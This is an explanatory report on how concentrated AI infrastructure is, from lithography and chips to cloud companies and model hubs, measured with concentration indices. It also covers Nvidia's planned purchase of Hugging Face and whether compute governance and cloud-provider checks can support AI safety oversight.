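# Concentration in AI infrastructure and whether safety oversight can keep pace

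## AI infrastructure, the bodies that oversee it, and the question of timing

AI infrastructure means the chips, data centres, cloud services and model-sharing platforms that people need to build, run and distribute AI systems. A few firms own most of it. In September 2026 Nvidia, the largest seller of AI chips, agreed to pay $12.93 billion for Hugging Face, the main platform on which developers share AI models. As of 4 December, Nvidia still expected to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026).

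On 19 November 2026 Volker Türk, the United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights, said at a summit in Geneva that "a handful of men" control much of the world's AI computing power. He said five technology companies own more than 70% of it, with "virtually no checks, no balances, no participation, and no accountability", according to The Straits Times' *AI being run in a ‘mediaeval’ way*. Epoch AI, a research organisation, similarly puts the combined share of Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle at 71% at the end of 2025.

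Türk criticized both the concentrated ownership of AI and the lack of testing, and the two problems call for different remedies. He pointed out that milk must pass layers of tests and rules before it reaches a shop, and he wanted AI regulated too. But milk is tested however many dairies a country has. If a court split each of the five AI companies in two, the ten successors could still release models that no outsider had examined, and having a regulator examine every model would leave the same five companies owning the computers.

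"Virtually no checks" is also too strong as a description of the law. Competition authorities in the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union, France, South Korea and China have opened inquiries into Nvidia, according to Kirkwood's *Nvidia is Building a Shield of Concentrated Power* (2025), though she judges that these efforts have largely stalled. The European Union also has a binding AI Act. It would be fairer to say that the existing checks reach too little of the industry or come too late.

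### One model's path from chip to user

In 2026 Nvidia added a model with 120 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, to its Nemotron family, according to Mint's *What would Jensen Huang’s Nvidia exit mean for open-source AI?* Nemotron models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download the trained parameters and run the model. Doing so depends on the work of a long chain of companies. Economists call a firm upstream when it supplies an input, and downstream when it buys that input and sells nearer the final user. A layer is a step in the chain with its own sellers and buyers.

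The supply chain begins with the design of AI accelerators, chips made for the calculations that AI requires. Nvidia leads with its graphics processing units (GPUs), which do many calculations at once. AMD is its most direct rival, and Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta design their own chips, mostly for their own data centres. Designers depend on specialised software and ready-made circuit blocks. *Competition in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), a background note from the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, lists Cadence, Synopsys and Arm as the leading suppliers. Nvidia also wrote CUDA, the software most programmers use to run AI work on its GPUs. CUDA has become the industry standard, so customers who change chips often have to change their code as well.

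Nvidia sends its designs for these chips to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for others. For the most advanced AI chips, the foundry is nearly always TSMC in Taiwan. TSMC prints the circuits with extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, has ever brought to market.

A fast processor is of little use if data reach it slowly. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron therefore make high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor. Packaging, which TSMC also dominates, joins the processor and memory into a single unit. It used to be a cheap last step, but *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) explains that it now determines how fast data move, how much power the unit draws and how many working units a manufacturer gets from several expensive parts.

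Other firms mount the finished accelerators in server racks, and data-centre operators link the racks with fast networking equipment, which Nvidia also sells. Nvidia entered the networking business largely by buying the Israeli firm Mellanox in 2020 for about $7 billion. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Huang confirms Nvidia's 'nonpublic' deal with China* describes the purchase as pivotal to Nvidia's rise in data centres.

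Cloud companies rent out computing time in these buildings. Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud are the largest worldwide. Oracle supplies large AI clusters, and Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent are strong in China. The five owners in Türk's complaint are the hyperscalers, the largest data-centre operators. Epoch AI reports that even OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable models), depend almost entirely on hyperscalers for computing power.

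All this machinery produces a file. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 120 billion parameters takes up about 240 gigabytes, which would fit on an ordinary laptop's disk. Anyone who has the file can make copies that no one can recall.

Most users find open-weight models through a model hub, a platform where developers publish, search for and download models and datasets. Hugging Face is the main one. By Nvidia's count, it holds more than 3 million models, and more than 200,000 companies use it. A bank that wanted the Nemotron model could download it there and adapt it to its own documents, but would then need accelerators to run it on, either its own or a cloud company's. Open weights free the bank from the model's developer but leave it as dependent as before on chips and cloud services. Because Nemotron's developer, Nvidia, also designs the chips, the bank gains less independence than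 it may think. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, cites earlier research that objects to the word "open" for the same reason.

Economists divide AI infrastructure into layers in different ways. Gambacorta and Shreeti count five: hardware, cloud infrastructure, training data, foundation models (general-purpose models that other developers adapt) and applications. Akimitsu goes further upstream, to electricity and refined minerals such as gallium. Gambacorta and Shreeti have no separate layer for distribution, where Hugging Face belongs. This omission matters for the Nemotron model because Nvidia designs the chips, sells the networking equipment and trained the model. If its purchase of Hugging Face closes, it will also own the platform where the bank looks for the model.

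### Competition authorities and safety oversight institutions

Competition authorities, such as the US Department of Justice and the UK's Competition and Markets Authority, enforce antitrust law, the law against monopolies and the abuse of market power. They examine whether a firm can harm its rivals and buyers. Kirkwood writes that when the Department of Justice subpoenaed Nvidia in 2024, officials were reportedly worried that the company made it hard to switch to other suppliers and penalised buyers who did not use its GPUs exclusively.

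A safety oversight institution tests, audits or regulates AI systems for danger to the public. Its staff ask, for instance, whether a model would help a stranger break into a hospital's network and whether the developer's precautions would prevent that. The answers do not depend on the model's price or its developer's market share. Public rules for this work range from binding law, such as the EU AI Act, to guidance, such as the risk-management framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, treats both as rule by the state and argues that the communities that share data, models or evaluation tools could also govern those resources collectively.

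Competition authorities deal with consolidation mainly through merger review. They examine a deal, normally before it closes, and can allow it, attach conditions or try to stop it. A horizontal merger joins firms at the same layer, as would happen if Nvidia bought AMD. The possible harm is clear because buyers lose a choice. A vertical merger joins firms at different layers of one supply chain, as when a chip designer buys a model hub. It is much harder to judge because it can help and hurt buyers at the same time.

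Merging a supplier with its buyer helps by removing a markup. Akimitsu cites a 1950 result by the economist Joseph Spengler: a chain of monopolies produces less and charges more than a single firm that owns the whole chain. To see why with invented numbers, suppose customers will buy Q units of computing at a price of P = 100 − Q. Each unit costs 20 to make, and a chip monopolist sells to a cloud monopolist that has no other costs. If the chip company charges w per unit, the cloud company earns most by selling (100 − w)/2 units. Anticipating this, the chip company earns most by charging w = 60. The cloud company then sells 20 units at a price of 80. If the two merge, the joint firm faces only the real cost of 20 and earns most by selling 40 units at a price of 60. Customers pay a quarter less per unit and get twice as many units, while total profit rises from 1,200 to 1,600.

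The harm is foreclosure, in which a firm uses its control of an input or a sales channel to shut out rivals who need it. If the invented example included a rival cloud company, the merged firm would have a reason to sell it chips late, at a high price or not at all. A chip designer that owned a model hub could do something similar, for example by giving prominence to models that run best on its own hardware. Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026) identifies this kind of steering as the thing to watch. Nvidia has promised that developers will not need its chips to use the hub. Officials have to weigh such promises and the likely savings against the incentive to break the promises, before anyone can observe the result.

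Suppose regulators believe Nvidia, conclude that developers who prefer AMD's or Google's chips will lose nothing, and let the purchase go ahead. That could be a sound decision on competition grounds, but the deal would still matter for safety. The hub's owner decides how to screen uploaded models, which ones to take down and whether to warn people who have already downloaded them. It also has to keep intruders out. Semafor's *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for nearly $13 billion* notes that a hacking incident at Hugging Face had already raised security concerns earlier in 2026.

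When it announced the purchase, Nvidia said it could help improve safety and model evaluation, among other things. It also described itself as the platform's largest contributor of open models and data. Nvidia would therefore control the rules for its own contributions as well as everyone else's. It might well enforce them better than a smaller company, since it has more money and engineers. But officials could confirm that rivals keep their access to the hub without learning how well Nvidia screens for dangerous models.

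Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, calls this kind of power private governance. A firm exercises it when its contracts and technical decisions set socially important conditions that the people affected can hardly negotiate. He sees the greatest risk where people need a service, cannot easily replace the provider, cannot see how it makes decisions and have no effective way to get those decisions reviewed. Competition law mostly deals with how easily customers can replace a provider, and Marciniak concludes that enforcing it is necessary but not sufficient. His subject is fundamental rights in the European Union, so his argument applies to the testing of dangerous models only by analogy. The analogy seems fair, because a customer who can switch hubs still cannot tell whether either hub screens its models well.

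Both kinds of body are open to regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it supervises. This can happen without bribery, because officials may rely on a company for the data and expertise they need to supervise it, or hope to work there later. Akimitsu cites the economist Luigi Zingales, who argues that market power makes the problem worse because it gives a firm both the means and the motive to acquire political power, which the firm can then use to protect its market position.

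### What consolidation might change, and when to act

Consolidation happens when fewer firms own more of a layer, or when one firm expands across several layers. Mergers are only one cause. ASML is the only supplier of extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines mainly because its two main competitors, Nikon and Canon, never commercialized the technology, and merger review cannot address that kind of lead.

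Consolidation may change what safety oversight must do. A regulator that supervises five data-centre owners instead of five hundred has fewer places to visit, but each owner has more money and more lawyers, and is harder for its customers to leave. If consolidation does change the work of oversight, safety institutions need to know who owns the infrastructure, and perhaps to have a say when ownership changes. Otherwise, they can leave market structure to the competition authorities and concentrate on testing models.

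The question of timing is whether oversight institutions should exist before consolidation happens. Türk opposes delay, which he told the UN Human Rights Council in September 2026 "only benefits the massive tech companies, their owners and enablers", as Euronews' *UN rights chief warns how AI could pose existential risk to humanity* (2026) reports. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026) warns that further gains in AI capability, together with preferential partnerships in chips and cloud services, may give a handful of companies a definitive advantage, which is a reason to act early. But the same brief describes how hard policymakers find it to monitor markets that change so fast, and rules that officials write early may fit badly a few years later.

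The time left to act before concentration sets in also differs by layer. In lithography, it has already run out. For model hubs, some months remain, because Nvidia does not expect to own Hugging Face until 2027. Competition investigations can easily take longer than that. Those led by staff at the US Department of Justice often take years and can run from one administration into the next, according to NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. A new safety institution would need a law, a budget and staff before it could examine any models.

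## How concentrated each layer of AI infrastructure is

Competition authorities usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), the sum of the squares of all the market shares. With shares in percentage points, the formula is

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000 on the index, and three equal firms score 3 × 33.3², or about 3,333. Squaring the shares makes large firms count for far more than small ones. A firm with 90% of a market contributes 8,100 points, and its rivals can add at most 100 however they divide the rest. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal firms that would produce the same score, so an index of 2,500 corresponds to four equal firms.

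Two firms with shares of a and b contribute a² + b² to the index before they merge and (a + b)² afterwards, a difference of 2ab. If a firm with 20% of a market buys one with 5%, the index rises by 200.

Under *Guideline 1* of the merger guidelines that the US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issued in 2023, a market is highly concentrated if its Herfindahl-Hirschman index is above 1,800. Officials presume that a merger is illegal if it raises the index by more than 100 points and either leaves it above 1,800 or creates a firm with more than 30% of the market. The companies can rebut this presumption with evidence.

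The 1,800 threshold is a judgement about where the danger begins, and officials have changed it before. They adopted it in 1982, raised it to 2,500 in 2010 and returned to it in 2023, and it still applies. The law firm Jones Day explains in *Innovation Effects Are Front And Center* (2026) that the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, supports keeping the 2023 guidelines because he thinks guidelines that change with every administration become largely worthless. In January 2026 a federal court cited the guidelines when it stopped Edwards Lifesciences from buying JenaValve, a rival developer of heart valves. The case did not test the threshold, because the products were still in clinical trials and had no sales from which to calculate market shares. The FTC won with company documents and testimony about how closely the two firms competed, so officials can evidently challenge a deal in a young market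 without a concentration index.

### From model use to lithography

Akimitsu measured concentration in most layers of the AI supply chain on this scale in a working paper dated 3 August 2026. The table gives his main results, with the equivalent number of equal-sized firms calculated from his index.

| Layer | Leading share | HHI | Equivalent number of equal firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of AI models | 19% (one firm) | about 1,150 | 8.7 |
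| Cloud services | 63% (three firms) | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Chip design tools | 74% (three firms) | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% (one firm) | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 | 1.0 |

Concentration rises steeply upstream. Akimitsu concludes that the public debate about AI monopolies has focused on model developers, the layer furthest from monopoly. The evidence for the upstream half of this claim is strong. ASML has no competitor in extreme-ultraviolet lithography, and no plausible error in TSMC's 90% share would bring packaging near the 1,800 threshold. Design tools are less clearly concentrated, since their score of 2,030 would have fallen below the threshold that officials used from 2010 to 2023.

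The downstream half is weaker, partly because of how Akimitsu handles small firms. He squares the share of every firm his source names. He counts the other firms in the market total but adds nothing to the index for them, as if each had a negligible share, so each result is a lower bound. The omission can't matter much in packaging, because a single rival with the other 10% would raise the index by only 100 points, to 8,200.

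Akimitsu's figure of 1,410 for the whole cloud market leaves out more than a third of it. Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) gives Amazon, Microsoft and Google 29%, 20% and 13% of worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2025. The squares of these shares are 841, 400 and 169, which add up to exactly 1,410, so the figure includes only those three companies. If none of the others had more than 5%, including them would add fewer than 200 points, so cloud services would probably still be below 1,800.

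A merger can be harmful even when the index is low. CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* reports newer Synergy shares of 28% for Amazon, 20% for Microsoft and 15% for Google. (It also gives the three a combined 67%, but these shares add up to 63%.) Suppose Amazon bought a cloud company with 4% of the market. The index would rise by 2 × 28 × 4 = 224, and the three largest firms would together contribute 1,649 points, so the index could easily remain below 1,800. But officials would presume that the merger was illegal under the 30% rule, because Amazon would have 32% of the market.

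Akimitsu's least reliable number is the one for model use. It comes from a single day's traffic on OpenRouter, a service that lets software developers send requests to many companies' models. Its users presumably want to switch between models, so they are a poor guide to everyone else. Chinese open-weight models drew about 66% of OpenRouter's activity in July 2026, and American developers' models 33%. The whole market is unlikely to look like that. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Cheap models can process a lot of text while earning little money, which may explain part of the gap.

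Akimitsu also reports an index of about 490 for model developers in 2025, but this index counts the frontier models each organisation released, so a model that hardly anyone uses counts as much as one with hundreds of millions of users. Neither figure can show whether model development is competitive.

The choice of unit affects the index even more. When Akimitsu groups the same model developers by country, the index for 2026 is about 5,539, because nearly all of them are American or Chinese. He also scores minerals by country. Gallium, a metal used in some chips, scores 9,804 because China produces about 99% of it. The score would be the same even if several Chinese companies competed to sell it. A government that controls exports can act as one seller, so the high score does indicate a risk that supply could be cut. But the 1,800 threshold is for firms, and a country's score of 9,804 isn't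 comparable with TSMC's 8,100.

For some steps in chipmaking, Akimitsu gives only the combined share of the leading firms. Five companies supply 70% of the equipment for chip factories, and five supply 90% of silicon wafers. He calls these steps near-chokepoints, but if the leading five were equal in size, they would contribute only 980 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index for equipment and 1,620 for wafers. There may still be severe bottlenecks within equipment, since the category combines many kinds of machine that cannot replace one another, including ASML's lithography machines.

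Akimitsu publishes his data and code and labels each number by how directly he could observe it. He describes the model figure as a proxy and says the cloud figure uses revenue in place of computing capacity. Anyone can repeat his arithmetic, but the inputs are harder to check because many come from commercial market researchers such as TrendForce and Counterpoint. For that reason, and because the paper has a single author, the numbers for the middle layers deserve less confidence than their four digits imply.

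### Nvidia's share with and without in-house chips

Akimitsu's paper gives no index for AI accelerators. He reports only that one firm supplies about 86% of them, based on analysts' estimates. That firm alone would contribute 7,396 points to the index.

Epoch AI estimates a much lower share for Nvidia because it also counts Google's and Amazon's in-house chips. It converts each chip into H100-equivalents by comparing its peak rate of 8-bit operations with that of Nvidia's H100 accelerator. Google's seventh-generation Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), for example, counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents. The conversion ignores differences in memory and software. Epoch AI considers it most accurate for training models, which is usually limited by calculation speed.

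Measured this way, Nvidia accounts for just over 60% of the world's AI computing power, and Google's and Amazon's chips account for most of the rest, according to *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), a summary of Epoch's work. A 60% share contributes 3,600 points, less than half of what an 86% share would. Google's TPUs make up nearly 4 million of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, a share of about 20%, which adds 400 points. This brings the total to about 4,000 before counting Amazon, AMD and Huawei.

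Which share is right depends on whether the buyer wants to own or rent its accelerators. Companies that want to own them have mostly been unable to buy TPUs, because Google kept them for itself and its cloud customers, so Nvidia's share for these buyers is closer to 86%. The 60% figure is more useful for companies willing to rent, since they can get TPUs from Google Cloud. Epoch AI notes that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, plans to sell them to outside customers such as Anthropic. If many more buyers follow, there will be less reason to leave in-house chips out of the market. Nvidia's layer is more than twice as concentrated as the US threshold under either definition.

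### Who owns the computing power

Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers' share of AI computing power grew from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025. Google has by far the most, with about 5 million H100-equivalents, or a quarter of the world's total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). A repost of Epoch's figures on longform.social lists Microsoft at just under 3.5 million, Amazon at 2.5 million, Meta at 2.25 million and Oracle at just over 1 million.

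With a world total of 20 million, the five owners hold roughly 25%, 17%, 13%, 11% and 5% of AI computing power. The squares of these shares add up to about 1,240, and smaller owners would add little, so ownership falls well short of "highly concentrated".

This is close to Akimitsu's 1,410 for cloud services, but only by coincidence, because cloud revenue is a poor measure of who has the chips. Amazon has 28% of cloud revenue and about 13% of AI computing power, while Google has 15% of the revenue and 25% of the computing power. Meta, the fourth-largest owner, doesn't rent out computing power, so it has no cloud revenue.

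An index of 1,240 can also be misleading for safety purposes, because officials chose the 1,800 threshold to catch mergers that might harm competition. A safety inspector who wanted to find most of the world's AI chips would care more about the five companies' 71% share, because those companies could tell the inspector where most of the chips are.

Epoch AI says chip companies mostly do not publish how many accelerators they sell, so its researchers estimate sales from revenue and average prices. They then divide the chips among owners, assigning all TPUs to Google, all Trainium chips to Amazon, and Huawei's chips to Chinese customers as a group.

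Nvidia's chips are much harder to assign. Nvidia has said that its four or five largest customers provide about half of its data-centre revenue, and Epoch AI divides this half using financial analysts' estimates. For example, analysts attributed 19% of Nvidia's total revenue in 2024 to Microsoft. Data centres brought in about 88% of Nvidia's total revenue, so Microsoft's share of the data-centre business was about 21%.

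Epoch's researchers then checked the shares against the companies' capital spending. If Meta had continued to buy 11% of Nvidia's data-centre products in 2025, the proportion of its capital spending that went to Nvidia would have fallen during an AI building boom. That seemed wrong, so they raised their estimate of Meta's share to about 13%.

They also adjust for discounts, since hyperscalers, the largest buyers, pay around 5% to 10% less for Nvidia's servers than smaller cloud companies do. If hyperscalers make up a fraction h of the market and get a discount of d, each dollar buys them (1 − hd)/(1 − d) times as many chips as the average price implies. With h at one half and d at 10%, that is 0.95/0.90, or about 6% more chips per dollar. The adjustment is small, but the discount shows that even a dominant seller lowers its prices a little for customers this large.

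About a quarter of Nvidia's computing power ends up in an "Other" category that Epoch cannot divide reliably. Much of it probably belongs to neoclouds, smaller companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. Some of it is in China in breach of US export controls. Epoch estimates that smugglers moved between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents of Nvidia chips to mainland China in 2024 and 2025. Epoch's official total for Chinese companies is about a million H100-equivalents, or just over 5% of the world's computing power. Adding the top smuggling estimate would more than double that total. The hyperscalers' 71% share would hardly change, because Epoch assumes that the smuggled chips came mostly through server assemblers and smaller cloud companies in Asia.

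Epoch's world total has also changed between publications. Early in 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put it at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. By May, Epoch put the total at about 20 million for the end of 2025 and estimated that sales had reached about 16 million by the third quarter of that year. The lower total therefore most likely reflects an earlier cut-off date, which makes a large difference because the world's stock roughly triples in a year.

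The same growth means the current figures quickly go out of date. Epoch expected the stock to grow about threefold again in 2026. If it has, about two-thirds of the world's AI computing power in December 2026 was added after the 71% estimate, and the five companies' share may have changed considerably.

CRN's *Hyperscale Data Centers Hit 1,300* reports that Amazon, Google and Microsoft own 58% of hyperscale data-centre capacity, but the underlying Synergy study covers only 21 large cloud and internet companies. According to longform.social, Synergy also found that hyperscale operators have 48% of all data-centre capacity. Multiplying the two shares suggests that the three companies own about 28% of the total. These figures include data centres that mostly store files or run websites, so they are weak evidence of how concentrated AI capacity is.

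### Owning chips and using them

OpenAI and Anthropic barely appear in the ownership figures, because Epoch AI assigns rented chips to the cloud company that owns them. Epoch AI estimates separately who uses the chips, and describes that estimate as more tentative.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the AI computing capacity running at the end of 2025. It could estimate this fairly well because OpenAI disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of electrical capacity at the time, which corresponds to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents given the kinds of chips it was likely to be running. About 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold by then, but some were still being delivered or installed. If installation takes one quarter, about 16 million were running and OpenAI used 11% of them, while if it takes two quarters, about 12 million were running and OpenAI used 14%.

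Anthropic probably used 1 million or more, and xAI 600,000 to 700,000. xAI, now part of SpaceX, owned most of what it used. Google and Meta together own about a third of the world's AI computing power, but they also use it to choose which advertisements and posts to show people, and Google rents much of its share to other companies. Epoch guesses that their frontier AI divisions used roughly 15% of the world's total. All five developers together probably used less than half.

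This is less concentrated than most people would guess from the attention these companies receive, but that may not last. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year from 2023 to 2025, while the world's tripled in 2025. In a simple projection by Epoch, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's AI computing power between them and grow a third faster than the world total. Their combined share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% in five. Epoch offers this as an illustration rather than a forecast, and such growth would require enormous spending. But it shows how two companies could come to use most of the world's AI computing power without owning a large data centre.

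A safety institution needs both sets of figures. It could learn from Microsoft or Oracle where many of OpenAI's chips are, but it would still have to deal with OpenAI to find out what the company trains on them.

### Model hubs

Akimitsu's paper has no entry for model hubs, and there appears to be no other sound estimate of Hugging Face's market share. Nvidia's count of the models on Hugging Face measures only the platform's size. Calculating market share would also require figures for its rivals and a decision about what to count.

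None of the obvious measures of concentration works well. Sales miss most activity because people can download open-weight models for free. Counting models gives an abandoned experiment the same weight as a model that thousands of companies use. Download counts can overstate or understate use, because an automated system may download the same file many times, while one person can download a model once and share copies with a whole company. Developers can also put the same model on several hubs, which makes it easier for users to leave any one of them.

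Nobody can say with confidence whether the index for model hubs would be 4,000 or 9,000. This uncertainty is a problem because Nvidia is about to make its largest move in the hub layer.

### Ties that the index leaves out

Even a perfect figure for hubs would not help much in assessing Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face. If Hugging Face had 90% of the hub market and Nvidia had no hub, the change in the index would be 2 × 90 × 0 = 0. The change is zero for any purely vertical merger, because the index describes competition within one layer, and a company that buys its way into another layer leaves the number of competitors there unchanged.

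Shareholdings between companies cause a similar problem. If two firms each have 30% of a market and one buys two-fifths of the other's shares, they still contribute 900 points each, or 1,800 in total, because they are separate companies. A full merger would raise the total to 3,600. Their behaviour would probably fall somewhere between that of two independent firms and that of a merged one, since a firm has less reason to undercut a rival when it receives part of the rival's profits. Cloud companies' investments in AI developers are more complicated still, because the investor may be both the developer's supplier and its competitor.

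Long supply contracts can also transfer control of chips without changing who owns them. Epoch AI reports that in 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. Epoch still counts the chips as xAI's, although a direct competitor now uses them. Microsoft likewise rents computing power from neoclouds and rents it to its own customers, but those chips count towards the neoclouds' share.

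An index that measures each layer separately can miss how much developers depend on a company that operates in several layers, such as Google. Google designs the TPU, owns about a quarter of the world's AI computing power, takes 15% of cloud revenue and trains its own Gemini models. None of these positions amounts to a monopoly, and in Akimitsu's table Google accounts for only 169 of the 1,410 points for cloud services. Yet a developer that rents TPUs from Google Cloud to train a competitor to Gemini depends on a rival for both its chips and its data centre.

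## How concentration makes safety oversight easier or harder

AI developers' dependence on a few cloud companies can help governments with oversight. If a developer can't train a frontier model without renting tens of thousands of chips from one of these companies, officials can ask the companies who is renting them. Researchers use the term compute governance for overseeing AI through the chips and data centres it needs. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), written by 19 researchers, several of them at OpenAI, makes the case for this approach. It argues that computing power is easier to govern than data, algorithms or skilled staff because it can be detected and measured, people can be denied access to it, and few companies supply it.

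### What a regulator can do with chips

Large clusters of AI chips are detectable because they need so much electricity and cooling. Sastry and colleagues give the example of a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100s that Amazon had announced. A server with eight of these chips draws 10.2 kilowatts, so the cluster draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting networking, storage and cooling. Its owner needs permits and a large power supply, and satellites can photograph the site. A regulator could use this evidence to list the companies able to train frontier models without asking any of them. But a photograph can't show which models a data centre runs, and an owner could hide one underground or inside another industrial site.

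Excludability means that whoever holds the chips can keep others from using them, if necessary by unplugging them. A regulator could therefore attach conditions to access, such as requiring developers to submit audit results before a cloud company lets them run a model on a large scale. Published ideas are much harder to withhold. In the 1970s, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

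Chips are quantifiable because officials can count them and look up how many operations each performs per second. Suppose each chip in a 20,000-chip cluster can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and achieves 40% of that in practice. In 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, the cluster performs

20,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 6 × 10²⁵ operations

A customer who rented 500 of the same chips for a week could have performed about 1.2 × 10²³ operations. An official who knew only the number of chips and the length of the rental could rule out that customer as the developer of a model that took 6 × 10²⁵ operations to train, about 500 times as many.

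Tracking chips from the factory is practical because there are so few suppliers. Sastry and colleagues suggest an international registry in which the manufacturer gives each chip an identifier and every seller reports each transfer. Auditors could then find out who last had a missing chip. Engineers would still need to find a way to add the identifier cheaply without damaging the chip. Smugglers would struggle to avoid the registry by making their own chips, since almost nobody can build a good enough factory. Epoch AI's highest estimate of the number of chips smuggled to China is more than five times its lowest, and a registry should narrow that range.

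Only the last of these arguments is about concentration. Chips are as easy to count, and 25-megawatt data centres as easy to find, when a thousand companies own them. Concentration does reduce the work of oversight, but officials could get most of that benefit today because TSMC and ASML already dominate their layers of the supply chain. Computing capacity is concentrated too. Governing Transformative AI's *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* puts the combined share of Amazon, Microsoft and Google at over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity, while Epoch AI's ownership figures for the three add up to about 55%. A merger that turned five hyperscalers into four would leave inspectors with only one fewer company to visit. Compute governance is therefore a weak reason to welcome more concentration, though it is a reason to use the concentration that already exists.

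Sastry and colleagues also describe much stronger controls, but disagree among themselves about whether any are desirable. Chip designers could limit how fast a chip exchanges data with chips outside an approved group, so that nobody could join small clusters into a large one. They could also build in a digital licence that a regulator has to renew, so that a chip would slow down or stop if its licence expired. A large training run could require cryptographic signatures from several parties, much as some nuclear weapons have locks that one person can't open alone. These controls would give a few people power over much of the world's computing, and an intruder who broke into the licensing system could switch off chips that hospitals or banks relied on.

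Even strong controls on large clusters would do little to limit the use of a model that is already public. Training takes thousands of chips, but running one copy of the model may take only a few dozen, and small models need far fewer. Algorithms also improve each year, so developers need less computing power to reach a given level of ability. A reporting threshold that covers every dangerous model today may miss equally dangerous ones a few years later.

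### Cloud companies as intermediaries

Governments already require private companies to do some checks on their behalf. Banks verify their customers' identities and keep records of payments, and airlines check passengers and turn some away. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist et al., 2024) proposes that cloud companies do similar work for frontier AI. A provider would protect the models on its servers from theft, record how much computing power each customer used, verify what its largest customers were doing and cut off customers who broke the rules.

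Suppose an unknown start-up rents 20,000 accelerators for three months. The provider would check who was behind the company and record its use. It could probably tell from the way the chips communicated whether the start-up was training a large model or running a finished one. If the law required developers to report large training runs and the start-up hadn't, the provider could alert the regulator and, if told to, end the rental. But unless it read the start-up's code and data, it couldn't tell what the model had learned from or whether the start-up had run a particular safety test. A regulator can use cloud records to decide which models to examine, but someone other than the cloud provider has to examine them.

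Heim and colleagues see this as a remedy for a weakness in current oversight, which often relies on developers to report on themselves even though they have growing reasons to hide things. Officials could check those reports against a provider's records. It helps that there are far fewer large cloud companies than banks. A customer would also find it harder to split a big job among several providers so that none noticed its size.

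In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 called for cloud companies to identify their foreign customers and report when those customers trained highly capable models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before anyone could learn much from it.

The proposal works best when the provider and the developer are separate companies. When Google trains Gemini on its own TPUs, it would have to keep records on itself. Heim and colleagues anticipate this and say a company should not escape its duties by calling its use internal. That closes a legal loophole, but officials would still rely on a company's reports about itself. A separate provider has a conflict of interest too, because it earns more by approving more customers. For that reason, Sastry and colleagues would have regulators decide who gets access and cloud companies only enforce those decisions. Some providers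 would also be watching their rivals, as xAI would if it kept records on Anthropic's use of Colossus 1. So a market with few cloud companies is easier to supervise, but the records are less trustworthy if those companies also train frontier models.

### Fewer developers and the pressure to race

Some people hope that concentration will also slow the competition to release new models. Grey and Segerie (2025) say in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that racing makes every kind of AI risk worse because it pushes companies to deploy systems before testing them adequately. With fewer competitors, each company might take more time.

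The distance between competitors probably matters more than their number. A developer with a two-year lead can spend six months on testing and stay ahead of 20 rivals, but a developer with a two-month lead can't spend that long and stay ahead of even one. Cotra observed in *Could a company overpower nations?* (June 2026) that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had stayed within a few months of one another for the last couple of years. Having only three companies at the front evidently has not given any of them a comfortable lead.

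Three developers could agree to slow down more easily than thirty, but competition authorities might treat an agreement among rivals to delay their products as a cartel, whatever its purpose. Mergers among cloud companies would not change how many developers compete, although the owner of scarce chips could hold back any developer by refusing to supply it.

### One host or ten

The effect of concentration depends on the kind of harm, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose each company that hosts AI models fails to stop a certain dangerous model with probability 0.2, and that hosts fail independently. If one failure is enough to cause harm, the probability of harm with n hosts is 1 − 0.8ⁿ, which is 20% for one host and 89% for ten. If harm occurs only when every host fails, the probability is 0.2ⁿ, which is still 20% for one host but about one in ten million for ten.

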